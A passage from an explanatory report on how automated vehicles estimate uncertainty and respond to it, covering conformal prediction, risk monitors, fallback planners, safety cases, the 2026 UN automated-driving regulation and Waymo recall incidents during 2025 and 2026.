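$m_t$ is 1 if the true position fell outside the radius (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens later margins, and a hit raises it by 0.01. Four hits therefore balance one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 20% for any sequence of data. If the working rate starts at 0.2, the observed miss rate over $T$ forecasts differs from 0.2 by at most $17/T$, or 0.017 after 1,000 forecasts.

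This recovers average coverage over time but not coverage at any particular moment. The car has to make errors in the snow before the margin widens, and if the working rate falls below zero, the radius becomes infinite and the planner cannot use it to decide where to drive. The method also needs the correct answers, which soon become available for forecasts but may never become available for the class of an unknown object.

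A car can also use the size of a conformal set to decide when to ask for help. *SafePath* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to driving with large language models, compares its method with KnowNo, which asks a person when several options remain in the set. KnowNo delegated every decision to a person at all five coverage levels tested. Even at the lowest level, its sets contained 2.2 options on average.

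SafePath's plans had an average collision rate of 0.13% on nuScenes without any delegation, compared with 0.27% for an earlier model, DriveVLM. However, nuScenes is recorded driving, so other road users cannot react to the plan.

### Choosing a response

Slowing down is the mildest response and helps with most kinds of uncertainty. Reducing speed from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 12 metres to 4 and gives the sensors more time. Slowing down can also be dangerous, for example if the car brakes suddenly in fast traffic.

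Widening the safety margins works when an object's position is known only roughly. But in a lane about 3.5 metres wide, an extra 1.4 metres on each side leaves only 0.7 metres, less than the width of the car. A planner that widens the margins for every uncertain forecast may find no path.

If only one sensor is uncertain, the car can rely on another. Suppose the camera puts a truck at 50 metres with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the lidar puts it at 44 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If their errors are independent, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives 44.2 metres. This method fails if the lidar is less precise than stated, as it may be in heavy snow.

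A remote operator can interpret an unusual scene, such as a police officer directing traffic, but needs time to understand it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 139 metres in ten seconds, so it must already be moving safely or standing still while it waits. The false-alarm rate also limits how many cars one operator can serve. If each request takes 30 seconds, 60 cars making two requests an hour each would keep one operator fully occupied, even if no two requests arrived at the same time.

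If none of these is enough, the car should reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of such conditions, because what it can still do depends on what has failed. For example, a car whose sensors all work could drive to a parking space. If its cameras are unreliable, it might still use lidar to reach the shoulder. If it can no longer find a safe path, it may have to stop in its lane.

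The new UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, under proposed guidance the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples given are stops in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway and in the nearest parking spot, and the consequences of stopping differ greatly among these places. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering association's proposal to revise the draft's list of reportable occurrences, notes that the draft does not require a report when a vehicle reaches this condition in an unsafe stopping place (a term the draft does not define) or when conflicts occur on the way. Without such reports, regulators could count a dangerous stop as a success.

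Some research systems choose the stopping place during the drive. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier method, AESOP, that checks whether a situation is unfamiliar and, if so, heads for a fixed fallback goal without checking whether the plan is safe. The paper's own method, FORTRESS, uses a model trained on images and text to find fallback goals, and penalizes places that are unsafe because of what they contain.

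### Closed-loop evidence

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what happens next, so the test measures the car's response as well as the risk prediction. Xiong and colleagues connected RiskMonitor to a simple policy that brakes to a standstill when the predicted risk is high. In NeuroNCAP's dangerous scenarios, this reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. A version of RiskMonitor that reads only the planner's internal vectors, without the predicted paths of other road users, reduced it to 26.5%.

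This is strong evidence that a monitor can give useful warnings early enough for the car to brake. It does not carry over directly to ordinary driving, because in these scenarios a collision was more likely than not and braking was often the right response. Stopping also does not prevent every collision, especially when another vehicle is approaching.

RiskMonitor learns to predict one kind of failure, whereas most scores described so far measure uncertainty in general. On nuScenes, its AUROC for finding UniAD's dangerous plans was 0.903, compared with 0.815 for the best of four deep-ensemble scores and 0.640 for Monte Carlo dropout. The dropout score measured how much the end of the planned path varied between passes. It may be high on an open road with several safe paths, and low when every pass produces a path towards the same collision.

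A simple geometric rule flags any overlap between the planned path and the planner's forecasts of other road users. With thresholds set to catch half of the dangerous plans, the rule's alarms were correct more often than RiskMonitor's for two of the four planners tested. With thresholds set to catch 70%, only about 15% of the rule's alarms for those two planners were correct, compared with 43% and 37% for RiskMonitor. The rule gives a score of zero whenever the forecasts show no overlap, so it cannot rank the dangers that those forecasts miss.

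In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) measured how a cautious fallback affects progress. Their planner scores thousands of possible paths. To measure uncertainty, they grouped 100 candidates into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and calculated the entropy of the total scores for each direction. When this or one of three other uncertainty scores exceeded a threshold, a fallback layer replaced the chosen path with the closest of 20 generally safe ones.

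| Measure (percent, higher is better) | Planner alone | With fallback, range over four scores |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 99.1 to 99.7 |
| Progress along the route | 86.5 | 8.2 to 13.2 |
| Overall driving score | 90.3 | 63.1 to 65.9 |

The fallback improved safety slightly but removed most of the car's progress. Sima and colleagues conclude that the fallback would be infeasible in practice. Although the evaluation uses simulation-based metrics, they describe it as open-loop, so it cannot show whether a car would recover and continue after a cautious action.

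The progress figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's test of failure detection. At a threshold of 0.8, the five-direction entropy caught 62.8% of failed plans and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. Since 15.6% of frames were failures, this implies alarms on about 30% of frames. Replacing 30% of the paths could not reduce average progress below about 56%, even if the replacements made no progress. The fallback must have been active much more often in the main test, so that test probably overstates the loss of progress at this threshold. False alarms are still a problem, since only about a third of the alarms were correct.

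Centaur instead adjusts the planner's weights during the drive to reduce this entropy. This raised the overall score to 92.6 while keeping progress at 85.9. But lower entropy only means that the planner is more confident. In one example, the adjustment did not change a confident but wrong plan, and an uncertainty threshold would miss such a plan too.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a safety layer to three existing planners and tests them in closed loop on Fail2Drive, a benchmark with both familiar routes and routes that differ from the training data. The layer improved driving scores and success rates for all three planners, and driving scores improved more on the unfamiliar routes. Most of the routes that succeeded only with the layer had ended in a collision without it, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared.

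Some of the avoided collisions ended with the car standing still because the safety layer found no acceptable recovery manoeuvre in its fixed library. The benefit depends on the available manoeuvres as well as on detection. These results cover the whole safety layer and do not isolate the contribution of an uncertainty score.

### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and use them to derive requirements for each learned component. The developer of an uncertainty monitor would therefore have to show not just an AUROC on a public benchmark, but which dangerous failures the monitor detects, how early it detects them, and whether the response reduces the harm.

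The safety case also has to cover how independent the monitor is of the network it checks. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the network, from wrappers, which add a second algorithm around it. A filter is efficient, but its performance depends closely on the network's. For example, feature collapse in the network can make density scores unreliable. A wrapper gives a separate prediction, but it adds computation and is often specific to one model. Even a separate network may miss the same objects if it learned from the same data.

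Evidence gathered before deployment is not enough, because the environment and the vehicle change. According to Hodge and colleagues, the system must keep checking during use that it meets its safety requirements, and log any violations that would invalidate the safety case. An update strategy should specify how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct its cause.

ISO 21448 is one of several standards that contribute to this argument. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise a deer. It distinguishes known from unknown scenarios, and hazardous from non-hazardous ones. Tests with collected examples provide evidence about known hazards. A monitor is most useful for unknown hazards, but evidence that it works on them has to be indirect, for example from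 tests on kinds of shift that the developers did not use when designing it.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles and covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. A developer following it would have to justify both the uncertainty monitor and the data used to set its threshold. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, without prescribing a design or a fixed pass mark. It also calls for indicators that show whether the safety case's claims remain true in use. For an uncertainty monitor, these could include unnecessary stops per 1,000 hours and the share of dangerous errors that occurred without an alarm.

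The newer ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* states that it covers design, testing and activities after deployment, but exempts systems already in use or under development when it was published.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

A vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance after deployment. Automated driving must be at least as safe as driving by a competent human.

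The regulation was not yet in force in early October 2026. According to the treaty notice for draft Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026), the contracting parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force in late January 2027. UN News had expected this to take about a month. Even once the regulation is in force, driverless vehicles will not receive automatic approval for public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

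A parallel Global Technical Regulation falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, explains that each country must decide through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the regulation. The draft requires manufacturers to submit a valid safety case.

According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, both sets of rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer that relies on an uncertainty monitor would therefore have to justify the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates mainly through its own safety case.

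The details are still changing. On 1 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group requested a clarification for some systems that can return control to a person. Under the clarification, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, these systems could begin a handover only if they could determine that the person was available to drive.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a vehicle with Level 3 automation must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the person responsible for taking over fails to do so, and must be able to change lanes during it. Changing lanes could let the car avoid stopping in a live lane, but it requires the car to perceive the neighbouring lane reliably when its perception may be at fault.

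## What robotaxi incidents show about unfamiliar conditions

To respond safely to an unusual scene, an automated vehicle has to recognise the problem, choose the right action and retain the reason for it until the danger has passed. Sometimes it also needs an answer from a person. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had failures at each of these steps in the year to November 2026.

Much of the evidence comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA, in which the company describes a defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the affected cars, so it can apply a remedy itself by updating the software or restricting where the cars drive. Neither the reports nor the press accounts of two later filings identify which uncertainty method, if any, the cars used. These sources therefore can't show whether an ensemble would have done better than a single-pass method, but they often show which step failed.

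### Hazards the car recognised but handled wrongly

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

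The software had detected the water but responded wrongly. Slowing down reduces the harm from hitting an obstacle much more than the harm from driving into deep water. If the entry for slowing down in real danger in the earlier cost table were 900 instead of 402, the probability above which the car should stop would fall from 0.24 to 0.07.

As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. In May, NHTSA asked for an amended report because Waymo was still developing the final remedy. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions may not have covered every flood.

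An earlier recall, of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, involved school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then moved off too early. The software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release in August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the stopped car as being in the bus's way. A detector of unfamiliar objects would probably not have helped, because the car had already recognised the bus and begun to yield.

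Waymo responded with a software update, completed on 17 November 2025, that prioritized staying still for the bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault. But the Austin school district listed at least five violations after the reported fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026.

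### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 report to NHTSA on freeway work zones, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 incidents. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones.

The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes them to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the work zone. The first would be a wrong response rather than a failure of recognition, but the report does not break down the seven cases by cause.

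Seven entries on one day are also weaker evidence than seven independent failures, because cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents and again after those in May. In June it released an update that improved the recognition of work zones and gave them priority over other hazards. The update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a work zone. Of all the remedies in the recall reports, this comes closest to acting on uncertainty, because the car can respond before it has confirmed the work zone. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a work zone.

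Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of the filing, gives the number of vehicles covered as 4,488 and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. This explanation doesn't establish whether the cars missed the closures or recognised them and responded wrongly. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

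By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In its order of 11 November, the DMV called them an imminent hazard to public safety because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. It cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and one on Interstate 280 in San Francisco that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. According to CBS News, the DMV said that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

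On Interstate 280, the patrol was holding traffic so workers could clear debris. Several officers had to block the robotaxi with their cars to keep it back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a work zone. A traffic break for debris may not have met that condition, although the public accounts do not explain why the car tried to pass.

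The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets while it worked on a fix.

### An instruction the car did not retain

The second recall of 19 November, also reported to cover 4,488 vehicles, followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies reports that the robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle.

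A Waymo crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same event, although the published copy omits the exact date. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin after an officer directed the other driver into the junction. The robotaxi was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), and nobody reported an injury. Waymo recorded the car as operating within its operational design domain, so that domain included a situation the software could not handle reliably.

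The car recognised the officer's signal and responded correctly at first, but then failed to retain the instruction. An uncertainty score computed from one camera frame could easily miss this kind of fault, because an image of a clear junction may closely resemble the training data.

Software with memory would estimate the probability that the instruction still applied. Suppose officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average, and the chance that they release it is the same at every moment. Three seconds after the officer disappears from view, the probability that the instruction still applies is $e^{-3/30}$, or about 0.90. A planner using this estimate would keep the car waiting.

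Waymo's remedy was a software update, which it began installing in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished installing on 6 November. The press accounts mention no restriction on operating conditions in the meantime.

### Too many requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's account to the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, the cars wait until someone answers. Some signals had been dark since noon without causing notable problems, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed the usual number, and response times increased.

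Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions. City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and said that people had to move more than 60 of the cars manually, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In a public account quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, Waymo emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

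The individual requests may have been sensible, but so many arrived together that the staff could not keep up. In the earlier example, one operator could serve at most 60 cars, so 20 operators could handle 1,000. If each car made six 30-second requests an hour instead of two, 50 hours of work would arrive every hour and the operators would complete only 20. After one hour, the backlog would be 30 hours of work, and a new request would wait 90 minutes. A real backlog would grow more slowly because a waiting car makes no further requests, but that car may be blocking traffic.

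According to the Stanford commentary, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, and clearing them may require moving particular cars first. Remote staff who treat every car as a separate case may struggle to do this. Waymo acknowledged at a city hearing, summarised by the transport agency SFCTA, that the surge also delayed answers on the telephone line for first responders.

During the outage, Waymo suspended service and directed cars to pull over. Its longer-term remedy was improved emergency procedures and a software update to help cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. If the update works by reducing the cars' requests for human checks, they will need to judge more dark junctions accurately by themselves.

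### Narrowing the operating conditions

The table compares the faults and remedies.

| Incident | Fault | Operating restriction | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | wrong response | none reported | completed in November 2025 |
| Power cut | too many requests for help | temporary suspension of service | update for dark junctions |
| Flood | wrong response | flood-prone fast roads at times of high risk | still in development in May 2026 |
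| Work zones, April and May | missed recognition, wrong response or both | freeway driving | completed in June 2026 |
| Officer directing traffic | lost memory | none reported | completed in November 2026 |
| Closed lanes, October and November | not established | all driverless freeway service | still in development in November 2026 |

Not counting the temporary suspension during the power cut, Waymo restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive in three of the six cases. Such restrictions can take effect much sooner than a software fix. Waymo restricted driving on the day of the flood, but the work-zone update didn't reach the last car until six weeks after the May incidents.

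A restriction can protect a car that does not recognise a hazard, provided that someone can predict where the hazard will be. Forecasters can identify roads at risk of flooding, and road authorities know about planned closures. Restrictions are much less useful for a sudden power cut or an officer who has just started directing traffic. They also do not fix the underlying fault, so the developer needs evidence that the software has improved before lifting them.

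Regulators can also impose such restrictions. Automotive Fleet reports that under rules adopted in 2026, the California DMV can limit a fleet's size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo claims a 95% lower rate of serious crashes and an 82% lower rate of crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An earlier comparison covering 50 million miles showed 81% fewer collisions with injuries (Santa Monica Daily Press, *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions*).

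Outside checks offer some support for these percentages but do not confirm them. According to BGR, a March 2025 Ars Technica review of Waymo's crash reports attributed the vast majority of the crashes to human drivers, but it relied on incidents reported by the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. That analysis compares Waymo with its earlier record, not with human drivers.

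Crash statistics also omit most of the failures described here. None of the eleven reported closed-lane entries caused a collision, so they would not raise the crash rate, even though driving through an active work zone endangers workers.

Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, eleven entries in 40 days amount to about one in 260,000 trips. Most trips probably never pass a closed freeway lane, so the failure rate at closures must be higher. Calculating it would require the number of closures the cars handled correctly.
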